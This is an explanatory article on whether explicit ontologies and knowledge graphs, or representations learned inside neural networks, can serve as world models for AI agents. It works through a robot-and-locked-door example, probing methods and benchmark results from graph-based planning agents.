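# Explicit Ontologies and Learned Representations as World Models in AI Systems

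## What are an ontology and a world model, and when does one serve as the other?

In artificial intelligence, an *ontology* is an explicit list of the types of entity in a domain, the relations they can have, and the constraints on both. A *world model* is a representation of the state of a world that a system uses to predict or act. Engineers write ontologies mainly so that people and programs can share a vocabulary. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, build world models so that the agent can predict the results of an action before taking it. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have brought the two subjects together. Some developers give these networks an explicit ontology to reason over, while other researchers search inside the networks for a world model that they learned without anyone programming it in. Whether an ontology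 can serve as a world model is partly a question for experiment and partly a question of definition, because people often use the two terms to mean different things.

### A robot, a key and a locked door

*Ontologies and Knowledge Sharing*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, lists the parts of an ontology: a vocabulary of classes and properties, an organisation of that vocabulary (usually a hierarchy, in which every apartment building is a building), and axioms that restrict how the symbols may combine. An ontology mostly leaves out particular things. An ontology of buildings, for example, would typically contain no actual building, because its designers cannot know in advance which buildings will turn up. Facts about particular things go into a separate store, which holds what is true at some point in time and changes far more often than the ontology does. Programmers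 usually write those facts as triples of entity, relation and entity, and a set of such triples is a *knowledge graph*.

One example is a robot in a hall with a key on the floor and a locked door to a storeroom. The ontology and the graph for this world fit in a few lines.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Types | Robot, Key, Door, Room, Status |
| Relations | a Robot or a Key is *in* a Room; a Robot *holds* a Key; a Key *fits* a Door; a Door *adjoins* a Room; a Door *has status* locked or unlocked |
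| Constraints | a Robot is in exactly one Room; a Key is either in a Room or in a Robot's grip, never both; a Door has exactly one status |
| Current facts | (robot1, in, hall), (key1, in, hall), (key1, fits, door1), (door1, adjoins, hall), (door1, adjoins, storeroom), (door1, has status, locked) |

A program can infer from this that the robot is not in the storeroom, because it is in the hall and a robot is in exactly one room. (In OWL, the standard ontology language for the web, someone would first have to declare that the hall and the storeroom are different rooms, because OWL allows one thing to have two names.) Adding a triple that gives door1 the status "unlocked" would contradict the table.

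But nothing in the table implies what happens when the robot uses the key. An English speaker infers from the word "fits" that turning the key unlocks the door. If the relation were renamed "r3", a program could still make every inference it could make before, but the reader would lose that hint. The key might stay in the robot's grip after the door unlocks, vanish as keys do in many video games, or jam in a rusty lock and change nothing. The types, relations, constraints and current facts in the table are compatible with all of these possibilities.

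A rule for how things change is missing. Poole and Mackworth's *State Spaces* defines a *state* as containing whatever an agent needs to predict an action's effects and to tell whether it has reached its goal. In the example, the facts about fitting and adjoining never change, so a state consists only of the robot's room (two options), the key's place (either room or the robot's grip) and the door's status (two options), which makes twelve states. A *transition function* takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The textbook's section *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* treats it as a partial function, one that gives no result for some inputs, because a robot cannot pick up a key in another room. Each action then has a precondition and an effect.

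| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| pick up key1 | robot1 and key1 are in the same room | robot1 holds key1; key1 is no longer in the room |
| unlock door1 | robot1 holds key1; key1 fits door1; door1 adjoins robot1's room; door1 is locked | door1 is unlocked |
| go through door1 | door1 adjoins robot1's room; door1 is unlocked | robot1 is in the other room |

A program can use these rules to search for a plan, and it will find one with three steps: pick up, unlock, go through. The rules follow the format of STRIPS, the planner that ran Shakey, one of the first AI robots. In this format, anything an effect doesn't mention stays as it was. The model therefore doesn't allow for someone else relocking the door, just as the textbook's model of a coffee-carrying robot doesn't allow for the robot dropping its coffee or someone stealing it. With only twelve states, an engineer could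 instead write out every transition in a table. But the coffee robot's world has 64 states, and adding a feature such as battery charge would change every row.

### State alone, or state and change

The term "world model" has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, the triples in the example are a world model once a robot uses them to act, because they represent the current state. In the strong sense, a world model also includes the table of actions or an equivalent.

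Reinforcement learning mostly uses the strong sense of "world model". *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) and the survey *World Models* (2026) both define the term primarily as predicting the next state from a state and an action. *World Models* credits a neural framework by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with making that usage influential. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) writes the function as Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ), where S is the state and A the action. In *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), the function can also return a probability distribution over next states, and the agent sees only camera images of the state.

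In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) deliberately choose the weak sense. They ask whether a network represents the current state and leave the effects of actions to later work. They note that, under this definition, the network Ha and Schmidhuber call a world model need not contain one. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, Marcus uses "world model" to mean the kind of explicit record that classical software keeps, such as a video game's record of entities and their locations, properties and motions. This is mainly a record of state, which the game's code updates.

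In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell finds no agreed definition of a world model and describes a finer scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT. A look-up table returns memorised answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows both. Only a simulator can help answer questions such as how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. On this scale, the triples about the robot are a map. The action table is closer to a simulator because it gives results for actions nobody has taken.

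Both explicit and learned models can be weak or strong. A street map is explicit and weak, while a network that predicts the next video frame from a joystick movement is learned and strong. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) describes explicit, executable simulators as transparent but requiring much manual effort to design and adapt, and learned neural models as flexible but less consistent over many turns.

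Ontologists disagree about how ontologies relate to world models. In *a bit more on World model versus ontology discussion from last weeks*, a post to their discussion forum, Berg-Cross (2026) describes ontologies as typically static and made for sharing knowledge, and world models as dynamic and made for decisions. Alex Shkotin replied that an ontology can contain a model of the world, at least of a small world such as a space station. Both seem right. An engineer can add types for actions, preconditions and effects to an ontology, which then holds a transition function, provided some program runs it. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) instead proposes using a knowledge graph for facts, a planning language for what actions require and bring about, and a state machine for how the environment responds. *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures* (2026) puts state and causal knowledge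 into one explicit "semantic model" that several agents share.

This dispute is largely about labels. A bare ontology, with no current facts, is not a world model in either sense. With those facts it can serve as one in the weak sense, and with rules of change as well it can serve as one in the strong sense, provided its vocabulary keeps the details those rules need. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a representation meant to determine whether a drawer will open, which can omit the drawer's texture but must keep the possibility of a latch. An ontology with no term for latches will fail at this task, however many correct facts it holds.

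### Extracted from the world, or from a network

Builders often extract such structures automatically, and "extract" also has two meanings. In one, a system builds the structure from text or from observation of the world. In *OntoAct* (2026), designers fix the entity types, relations, attributes and permitted forms of axiom before learning starts. The method then induces particular facts and conditional axioms from records and links each item to its sources. CoA-Text2OWL, one of the systems in the survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), automates more of this work, using several worker agents and a manager agent to build the ontology itself from large texts. Both systems produce a set of claims about the world. The survey warns that semantic consistency does not guarantee factual correctness. In the example, if the graph listed the locked door as "unlocked", it would still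 satisfy every constraint, but the robot would walk into the door.

In the other meaning, a researcher extracts the structure from a trained network. "The network represents door1 as locked" is a claim about the network, so testing it requires different tools from checking whether the door is locked. The claim can be false even when the door is locked, if the pattern the researcher found in the network has little to do with doors. It can also be true when the door is unlocked, in which case the network represents the door incorrectly.

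### What probes and interventions can show

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing an input. A language model of moderate size produces a few thousand of them at each layer for each word or word fragment. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact about the world from these numbers. A researcher probing for whether the door is locked would run many short stories about robots and keys through the network, recording the activations h at the end of each story and whether the door was locked by then. A *linear* probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b, and predicts "locked" when the total is positive. If it succeeds on stories not used to fit the weights, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

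Or the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so a probe could do well only by memorising the tags. They call the gap between real and control accuracy *selectivity*. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as the probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the second could have done so by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task, whereas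 dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

Measuring selectivity can also change what a researcher concludes about the network. A probe on ELMo's first layer was more accurate than one on its second (97.2 to 96.6), but the probe on the second layer was more selective (31.4 to 26.0). For numeric targets, such as a city's latitude, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) shuffled the targets ten times and reported how much of the resulting error a probe on the true targets removes (*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*).

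Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property, which seems slightly too strong. A control task guards against a probe that is too powerful, but it doesn't show whether the network computed the property or merely passed it along from the input, or whether the network uses the property.

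To test whether a network uses the information it encodes, researchers use *interventions*, in which they deliberately change the activations and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. In a 2017 case that Li and colleagues retell, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to continue product reviews and found a single neuron that tracked a review's mood. The network wrote negative continuations when they held the neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a later case from Anthropic, a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images. Beckmann and Queloz grant that even such a specific pattern could merely correlate with the bridge, since any efficient predictor will contain quantities that correlate with its subject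 matter. They are persuaded by the intervention, in which the model described itself as the bridge when the pattern was set to ten times its normal maximum.

That is good evidence that the pattern influences the output, but weaker evidence about its ordinary use, because no ordinary text activates it so strongly. A modest edit with a specific predicted effect is more informative. In the door story, a researcher would shift the activations from "locked" to "unlocked" and expect the robot to enter the storeroom in the next sentence, still holding the key.

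### The criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

Li and colleagues turn these tools into a definition, in the form of a diagram:

```
   X ---f₁---> Z ---f₂---> Y
   ^           |           |
   α           g           h
   |           v           v
   W ---φ₁---> M ---φ₂---> A
```

The world W, here the real hall with its key and door, is at the lower left of the diagram. An observation function α maps the world to an input X, such as a written account of what the robot did. The network runs along the top and maps X to an output Y, the next word. Cutting it at some layer splits it into f₁, which maps the input to the activations Z, and f₂, which maps the activations to the output. M is a simplified version of the world, such as the twelve states. The function φ₁ maps W directly to M, as a person does by looking into the hall and noting where things are. A probe g maps Z to M. The network contains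 the world model M if this part of the diagram commutes, meaning that both routes from W to M give the same result, φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, where the functions on the right apply from right to left.

As it stands, the definition is trivial to satisfy, because anyone could choose an arbitrarily complicated g, call its results M, and define φ₁ as whatever makes the routes agree. Li and colleagues therefore require g and φ₁ to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For example, g might be a weighted sum, the value of a single neuron, or a very small network. When the world is too messy to describe mathematically, they accept as φ₁ a description that a person can readily apply, though they admit that this class is vague. The equations need to hold only approximately, so a network that mixes a world model with rules of thumb can still qualify.

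They call a world model *learned* only if no comparably simple function computes M directly from the input. If a story ends with the words "the door is locked", a probe that finds "locked" in the activations has only recovered what the input stated. The story has to leave the door's status to be worked out, for example by saying that the robot turned the key and then turned it back. The input can also contain the information in a much less obvious form. By a theorem of Floris Takens, a series of single measurements from a system with n variables usually contains, in any window of 2n + 1 consecutive values, a smoothly distorted copy of the whole system. A researcher who finds that copy inside a network may therefore have found a property of the data rather than something the network learned.

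In an *emergent* world model, no comparably simple function recovers M from the output either. If engineers train a network to answer whether the door is locked, its activations must contain the answer somewhere, so finding it there is unsurprising. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

A world model can meet both conditions and still have no effect on the output, if f₂ uses other parts of the activations. It is *causal* when it affects what the network does. In the complete version of this condition, M determines the entire output, which Li and colleagues expect only for synthetic tasks such as clock arithmetic. The weaker version uses the right-hand column of the diagram and concerns one aspect A of the output, such as whether the robot enters the storeroom next. A function h extracts this aspect from the output. M is causal for A if A varies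 and h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g, which means that what M implies about the aspect matches what the network produces. The mood neuron is causal in this weaker sense because it governs the tone of the continuation, though it does not determine the next letter.

Li and colleagues suspect that the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems is a *local* world model, one that holds for some kinds of input and not for others. They also don't infer a world model from performance, as one would under behavioural definitions such as that of Keyon Vafa and colleagues. A program could play tic-tac-toe perfectly from a stored list of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that it had a model of the game. Their approach has a limitation, which they state at the start. A network could meet every condition for the door's status and still have no way to predict what the key does.

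### A map already in the text

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama-2, a language model from Meta. They called these "the basic ingredients of a world model". Li and colleagues object that counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography, so it would take more work to show that Llama-2's map meets the "learned" condition.

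Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did much of that work by repeating the probing on the same places and people with static word vectors, which compress co-occurrence statistics into one fixed list of numbers per word and involve no computation on the input. He also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, so that each place had its own vector. R² in the table is the share of variation that a probe explains. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

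| Source of the numbers | R², latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia entry vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Llama-2 is clearly better at predicting locations, and the entry vectors have the advantage that the right place is already identified. But much of Llama-2's lead over the word vectors comes from getting the country right. Using the average position of a place's country as the prediction gives an R² of 0.96 or more. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and true latitude is only 0.35 on the full set of names. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the probe's training, the predictions for that continent were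 worse than guessing the average, for every source.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why word counts should contain a map. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j occur close together. Word-vector methods summarise a table whose entries are roughly log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. If this value depends only on distance for place names, the main patterns in the table are waves across the map, with the longest waves strongest, and a weighted sum of these waves is enough to recover a coordinate. The same argument explains why the months form a circle. The circle remains even after every sentence that mentions two months together is removed, because many other words vary with the season and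 carry the same information. An ontology's hierarchy of types may have a similar origin. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that words co-occur less the further apart they are in WordNet, a large hand-made hierarchy of word meanings, and derives tree-like geometry from this pattern.

The wave account also suggests that the failure on the missing continents may lie partly with the probe, because a sum of waves fitted to one region can be badly wrong outside it. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding does not show that language models have world models, but he does not conclude that they lack them. Geography is an easy subject for word counts because cities stay where they are, whereas statistics gathered in advance cannot show where a particular robot has just put a key.

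### Three tests

The same three questions apply to a graph that an engineer wrote and to a pattern in a network's activations.

To check whether a graph represents the state, someone compares its triples with the world. For a network, a simple probe has to recover the facts from the network's internal representations, and it has to do so better than the same probe applied to the raw input and to static word vectors.

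One test is whether the structure predicts change. Given a state and an action, the structure and whatever program or layers run it must together produce the right next state, including everything the action leaves unchanged. The triples about the robot and the door fail this test until someone adds the action table.

One test is whether the system's behaviour depends on the structure. A researcher can change door1 from "locked" to "unlocked", in the graph or in the activations, and see whether the robot now heads straight for the storeroom. Explicit structures can fail this test as easily as learned ones. For example, a language model given a flawless graph may still answer from its training alone.

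## Can an extracted graph of entities and relations guide an agent?

An agent that starts from text must first build its graph. Suppose a note reads, "The robot is in the hall, where a brass key lies on the floor. The storeroom key fits the storeroom door, which is locked." Turning this note into the kind of structure shown earlier takes up to five steps.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Find entities | robot, hall, brass key, storeroom key, storeroom door |
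| Extract relations | (brass key, in, hall), (storeroom key, fits, storeroom door), (storeroom door, has status, locked) |
| Merge duplicates | "brass key" and "storeroom key" become key1 |
| Induce a schema | types Key, Door and Room; a Key *fits* a Door |
| Induce general axioms | unlocking a door requires holding a key that fits it |

Older systems used a separately trained model for each step. Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* how a single prompt to a language model can now produce entities and relations together, often with fixed checks afterwards for duplicates and schema violations. Merging remains a separate step because, as *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) points out, phrases taken from text have to be made consistent with each other. The last step usually needs a record of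 what happened when someone tried to open doors, in addition to a description.

*AutoOntic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2026) automates the first four steps. A language model extracts triples with a type for each entity. The program then groups type labels that have similar vectors, and the model checks whether the labels in each group mean the same thing. "Movie" is merged with "film", but "documentary film" stays separate because a documentary is a kind of film. The program then builds the hierarchy one type at a time, roughly from general to specific. It estimates how general a type is from the range of relations the type takes part in. For each new type, the model checks whether an existing type is its parent and, if not, whether it is the parent of an existing type, so a type added later can correct an earlier placement. The types then help determine which entities to merge,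 for example by keeping Paris the city separate from Paris the person.

Finally, the program works out which types each relation can connect. If keys and swipe cards both open doors, it finds the nearest common ancestor of Key and Swipe Card in the hierarchy, perhaps Access Device, and makes that the permitted subject type for "opens".

### Where errors enter

That last step can also spread errors. If the model had filed swipe cards under Stationery, the nearest common ancestor might be Object, and the constraint would allow any object to open a door. Chepurova and colleagues compared their results with hand-made ontologies for ten topics based on Wikidata. Entity types matched the reference exactly in 54 to 59 percent of cases, and more than 90 percent were either the right type or a broader or narrower version of it. The constraints on relations matched exactly in only 9 to 12 percent of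 cases. When the depth of the hierarchy was capped at ten levels, the share of constraints on a relation's subject that were related to the right type rose from 46 to 97 percent with one model, but exact matches fell from 9.6 to 4.5 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from constraints so broad that they exclude little.

The same model also missed facts, recovering between 43 and 83 percent of the reference facts that a sentence supported, depending on the subject. Nearly half of the reference facts had no support in their sentence. For example, one sentence is about a series of paintings of the Great Migration, but its reference fact is about the painter Jacob Lawrence, whom the sentence never names. An agent that reads "the drawer is empty" has the same problem if an earlier message said which drawer.

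Language models seem to invent fewer triples than they used to, at least when good models work from carefully written text. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) tested seven leading models on research articles about children's mental well-being and found mostly faithful triples with limited hallucination. *A Unified Benchmark for Evaluating Knowledge Graph Construction Methods* (2026) lists less blatant errors, such as reversed relations, misread relations, disconnected graphs, and triples like (median age, is, 63 year), which tre
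s a number as an entity. *LEC-KG* (2026) adds that early mistakes in step-by-step systems carry into later steps, and that language models favour common relations over rare but important ones. That bias could badly hurt an agent whose task depends on a rare relation. In a house's graph, "in" will appear hundreds of times and "fits" perhaps once, but a robot needs "fits" to leave the hall.

Scale is no longer much of an obstacle. Gao, Huang and colleagues (*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, 2026) cite a set of graphs with more than 900 million nodes, built from over 50 million documents. A program then induced their schema. They consider methods for extracting facts from text mature, and methods for extracting rules and other general knowledge much less so.

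### The graph as a memory to search

The simplest way to use a graph is to look things up in it. *AriGraph* (Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent that plays text games a graph as its memory. After each move, GPT-4 extracts triples from the game's description of the scene, compares them with the graph's existing triples about the same objects, and replaces any existing ones that are out of date. If the agent takes a key from a locker, GPT-4 replaces (key, is in, locker) with (key, is in, inventory). The graph also stores the full text of every scene, linked to the triples extracted from it. Before each decision, the program retrieves the triples most similar to the current plan, follows their links to neighbouring triples, and adds the old scenes that share the most triples with the results. GPT-4 reads all this, updates its plan and picks a move.

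This is a world model in the weak sense only, so GPT-4 has to predict the effect of each move itself.

The triples came entirely from play, but the agent had a good deal of human help. The extraction prompt contains examples close to the games, such as "key, is in, locker". Hand-written code recognises which triples represent rooms and exits, so that the program can list the exits the agent has not tried. The opening text of the cooking game explains what each appliance does, because neither people nor language models could win without this information.

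For comparison, Anokhin and colleagues tested the same planning and decision modules with other kinds of memory. A score of 1 means the agent finished the game, and each figure is the average of the best three of five runs.

| Memory | Treasure Hunt | Cooking | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Running summary | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Retrieval of similar past scenes | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
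| Simulacra (also weighs recency and importance) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Reflexion (learns from failed attempts at the same game) | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| AriGraph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| AriGraph without stored scenes | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| AriGraph without the exploration aid | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| AriGraph with LLaMA-3-70B instead of GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The row without stored scenes best shows what the triples contribute. With triples alone, the agent does far better than with ordinary retrieval. In Cleaning, it also does better than with both triples and stored scenes, which describe objects that have since moved. In Cooking, the stored scenes matter more, presumably because the agent needs the exact wording of the recipe. So a graph that replaces stale facts has an advantage over stored past observations. It is harder to tell how much of that advantage comes from the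 graph's form, because the agent also has a "go to" command that computes a route from the graph, and none of these variants removes it. The language model matters at least as much as the type of memory, since most of the advantage disappears with LLaMA-3-70B.

A test on NetHack, a dungeon game, gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. An agent that saw only its current room scored an average of 342 without AriGraph and 593 with it. A similar agent that saw the whole explored level averaged 675. Each average covers only three runs, and scores varied widely between runs.

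Anokhin and colleagues did not measure the graph's accuracy, because the same facts can be written in many equivalent ways. They instead tracked its size, which levelled off once the agent had learned its surroundings. A high score does not show that the graph was accurate, because a language model can compensate for a mistaken triple or ignore it.

### The graph as a planner's state

A planner is much less forgiving. It is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to a goal, and it takes its input literally. Most planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which splits a task into two files. The *domain* contains the types, the relations (called predicates) and the actions. The *problem* contains the particular objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. The earlier rule for unlocking a door looks like this in PDDL,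 where a question mark introduces a variable:

```
(:action unlock
  :parameters (?r - robot ?k - key ?d - door ?m - room)
  :precondition (and (in ?r ?m) (holds ?r ?k) (fits ?k ?d)
                     (adjoins ?d ?m) (locked ?d))
  :effect (not (locked ?d)))
```

This one rule covers every robot, key, door and room. The actions for picking up a key and going through a door take the same form. The problem file is mostly the knowledge graph with the words reordered, so (key1, fits, door1) becomes (fits key1 door1). The goal is (in robot1 storeroom).

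At the start, the planner finds that the robot can't unlock the door because it isn't holding the key, and can't go through the door because it's locked. Picking up the key is the only action whose preconditions hold. The world is so small that each later step also has only one possible action.

| Step | Action | Fact removed | Fact added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick up key1 | (in key1 hall) | (holds robot1 key1) |
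| 2 | unlock door1 | (locked door1) | none |
| 3 | go through door1 | (in robot1 hall) | (in robot1 storeroom) |

The planner worked out these states before the robot moved, taking the removals and additions from the action rules.

Planners of this kind usually treat any fact missing from the problem file as false, so extraction errors can lead to wrong results. If the extractor missed (fits key1 door1), the planner would report that no plan exists. If it missed (locked door1), the planner would return a one-step plan that fails at the door.

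### Keeping the state accurate

*L3M+P* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such errors matter for a household robot. The robot starts with a complete graph and a PDDL domain that includes every action rule. When someone reports a change, such as "Gary placed the red pen on the table", GPT-4o decides which triples to remove and add. When someone requests a task, GPT-4o writes the goal and a planner finds the actions to reach it. So GPT-4o extracts only changes in relations between objects that the graph already contains.

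They simulated a house in which people move things and ask for help, and varied how GPT-4o handled the updates. GPT-4o read the whole graph in some versions and only a retrieved part in others. The most elaborate retrieval method turned the report into a small graph and searched for the best match in the large one. Some versions also checked each update against the domain and asked GPT-4o to try again if the update was malformed.

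| Method of updating | Correct updates (%) | Successful plans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | – | 67.5 |
| Whole graph | 71.5 | 72.5 |
| Whole graph, with checks | 71 | 72.5 |
| Simple retrieval | 77.5 | 80 |
| Simple retrieval, with checks | 92.5 | 85 |
| Graph-matching retrieval | 96 | 87.5 |
| Graph-matching retrieval, with checks | 98 | 90 |

Every row uses the same planner and action rules, so the differences come from the graph's accuracy. A graph that is never updated still supports two thirds of the plans, because many tasks involve nothing that has changed. Careless updating adds only 5 points, and better retrieval and checking add another 17.5. But no row removes the planner or replaces the graph with plain notes, so the experiment can't show how much either contributes.

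One failure shows how directly the plan depends on the graph. When someone reported that Jessica had turned off the laundry room light, GPT-4o should have changed the light's status, but it instead removed the triple that placed the light in the laundry room. A user later asked the robot to turn off all the lights, and the plan included that one because the graph still had its old status. The error changed the plan predictably, as a deliberate edit to the graph would.

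In a second simulator, L3M+P succeeded in 65 to 90 percent of runs across five kinds of chore, while a version that used only the robot's camera succeeded in 0 to 55 percent. The comparison mostly shows the benefit of telling the system about changes the robot could not see.

### How much the planner contributes

*ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of the planner itself. The researchers wrote an ontology of indoor spaces and a matching PDDL domain with 16 actions. They filled the graph from the annotations of an existing set of building scans, rather than extracting it from raw text or images. Each class in the ontology corresponds to a type in PDDL, and each property to a predicate. An OWL reasoner adds facts that follow from the ontology, such as that an object the robot carries is in the same room as the robot. In one scene, the reasoner expanded 2,908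 triples to 19,394. GPT-4o interprets the request, queries the graph for the relevant objects and writes the goal. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, then finds the actions.

OntoPlan succeeded on 89 percent of 150 tasks in five buildings. SayPlan, in which a language model writes the plan from a retrieved part of the scene, succeeded on 27 percent, and DELTA on 13 percent. DELTA is the more informative baseline because it used the same domain and planner as OntoPlan. It usually failed before the planner could help, often because the language model had specified the problem incompletely. OntoPlan avoids most of that risk by copying the starting facts from the graph.

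Nam and colleagues then removed one component at a time, a procedure called *ablation*. Without the query tool, GPT-4o had to read the entire scene. The success rate fell only from 89 to 87 percent, but in the largest scenes the system used 72,700 tokens (word fragments) per task instead of 19,700. Without the planner, GPT-4o received the same selected facts, goals and action rules but wrote the sequence of actions itself, and the success rate fell to 31 percent.

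So selective retrieval saves money here but has little effect on success, and the planner accounts for most of the gain. The 31 percent figure somewhat exaggerates the planner's contribution, because the version without the planner had a single attempt, while the full system divides the task into subgoals and revises them when planning fails. GPT-4o is also an old model. Still, even with the right facts and rules in its prompt, it clearly did not apply them reliably over a long plan. The ablation also does not show that the graph is unnecessary, since the version without the query tool still took its facts from the graph.

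All 149 plans that OntoPlan returned could be carried out. Its remaining failures mostly involved matching a phrase in the request to the wrong object or place, a language error that a planner can't fix.

### Objects the agent has not seen yet

OntoPlan depends on knowing the whole scene in advance. If nobody has told the robot where the key is, an ordinary planner reports failure, although a person would start looking in drawers. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *MemPlan*, handle this by adding a placeholder, an "unknown key", to the planning problem, along with possible locations that the robot can check. Each check has a price:

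cost = 1 + 10 × max(0, 0.5 − relevance)

Each place gets a relevance score between 0 and 1, based on a comparison of the goal with the part of the memory graph around that place. Ignoring rounding, the penalty for checking a drawer is 1 if its score is 0.5 or more, and 5 if its score is 0.1. The planner favors plans with a low total penalty, so the robot tends to try likely places first. If the robot checks a place and the key isn't there, the program rules that place out. The program carries out only the first action of each plan, then plans again with any new information.

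A small language model, which Song and Hoehndorf trained on 17,000 examples of turning game descriptions into triples, extracts the facts from text. The program rejects any triple that doesn't fit the types and relations in the domain. The action rules stay fixed during play. One set came with ALFWorld, a collection of household tasks in text form, and Song and Hoehndorf built another from a benchmark's public documentation. For the games that *AriGraph* also uses, GPT-5.1 drafted seven domains from descriptions of the rules. Five were valid on the first attempt and the other two after one round of corrections. A language model can therefore write usable action rules from an explanation of the game, which is easier than discovering them through play.

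On ALFWorld, MemPlan completed all 134 tasks in an average of 6.9 steps. GPT-4o alone completed 21 percent, and with a description of the domain in its prompt it completed 86 percent, so the description helps even without a planner. ReAct, a method that prompts a model to reason before each action, completed 98.5 percent with GPT-5.1 but took 10.9 steps. With a strong enough language model, the planner mostly saves steps on these tasks. The gap in success rate is wider on Robotouille, a cooking benchmark. When actions take time to have their effect, MemPlan succeeded in 41 percent of tasks and ReAct with GPT-5.1 in 25 percent.

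MemPlan's ablations on the seven text games separate several uses of memory.

| Version | Score | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.00 | 31 |
| All places cost the same to check | 1.00 | 38 |
| No record of places ruled out | 0.64 | 60 |
| No conversion of text to facts by the trained model | 0.55 | 60 |
| No placeholders | 0.27 | – |

Using the graph to rank likely places saves seven steps but does not change the score. Remembering which places don't contain the key matters more, as does having any way to represent a key whose location is unknown. Both improvements come from describing the state better, including what the agent doesn't know. But every version keeps the planner, and seven games are a small sample.

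### Learning the rules from records

In the systems above, the action rules come from people, documentation, or the language model's judgement as it acts. *OntoAct* instead infers them from records of past actions, within a hand-made schema. For ALFWorld, a language model reads up to 24 recorded actions at a time and proposes conditions for an action using five supplied predicates, such as whether the agent is holding the object. The program keeps a rule only if at least one recorded success satisfies it and no recorded success contradicts it.

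This test catches careless rules but not rules that fit the records by coincidence. If every recorded unlocking happened in the hall, a rule that doors unlock only from the hall would fit the records. A short, handmade list of permitted conditions makes such coincidences less likely.

OntoAct uses a language model rather than a planner to propose each action, and a checker blocks any action that violates a learned condition. Missing information does not block an action, whereas PDDL normally treats a missing fact as false.

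The main test uses simulated factories, each with a hidden fault and a file of old maintenance logs. One log might record that machine B stopped because machine A had failed, and another that machine C stopped because B had failed. If C stops again, an agent that combines these logs can look for the cause by checking B and then A. The methods that learn from records all received the same files and used GPT-5.6 Luna. In the largest factories, OntoAct repaired 90 percent of the faults, with 1.6 mistaken repairs per episode. IfR, which stores its rules as ordinary sentences, repaired 65 percent, with 17.8 mistaken repairs per episode. On faults that required linking several logs, OntoAct repaired 82 percent and IfR repaired 24 percent. IfR did slightly better on faults that required ruling out known explanations. The researchers designed this benchmark themselves, and dependencies between components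 suit a typed graph well.

Two further comparisons help to explain the gain. In the medium-sized factories, OntoAct's first three suggestions included the true fault in 25 of 36 cases, against 4 of 36 for IfR. The structured knowledge therefore seems to produce better guesses as well as block bad actions. The second comparison comes from Mars, a survival game with altered rules, and covers only conditions that both methods had learned correctly. Learning a rule correctly evidently does not ensure that a language model follows it. OntoAct's language model proposed actions that violated these conditions in 70 of 245 cases, and the checker stopped all 70. IfR carried out such actions in 20 of 107 cases.

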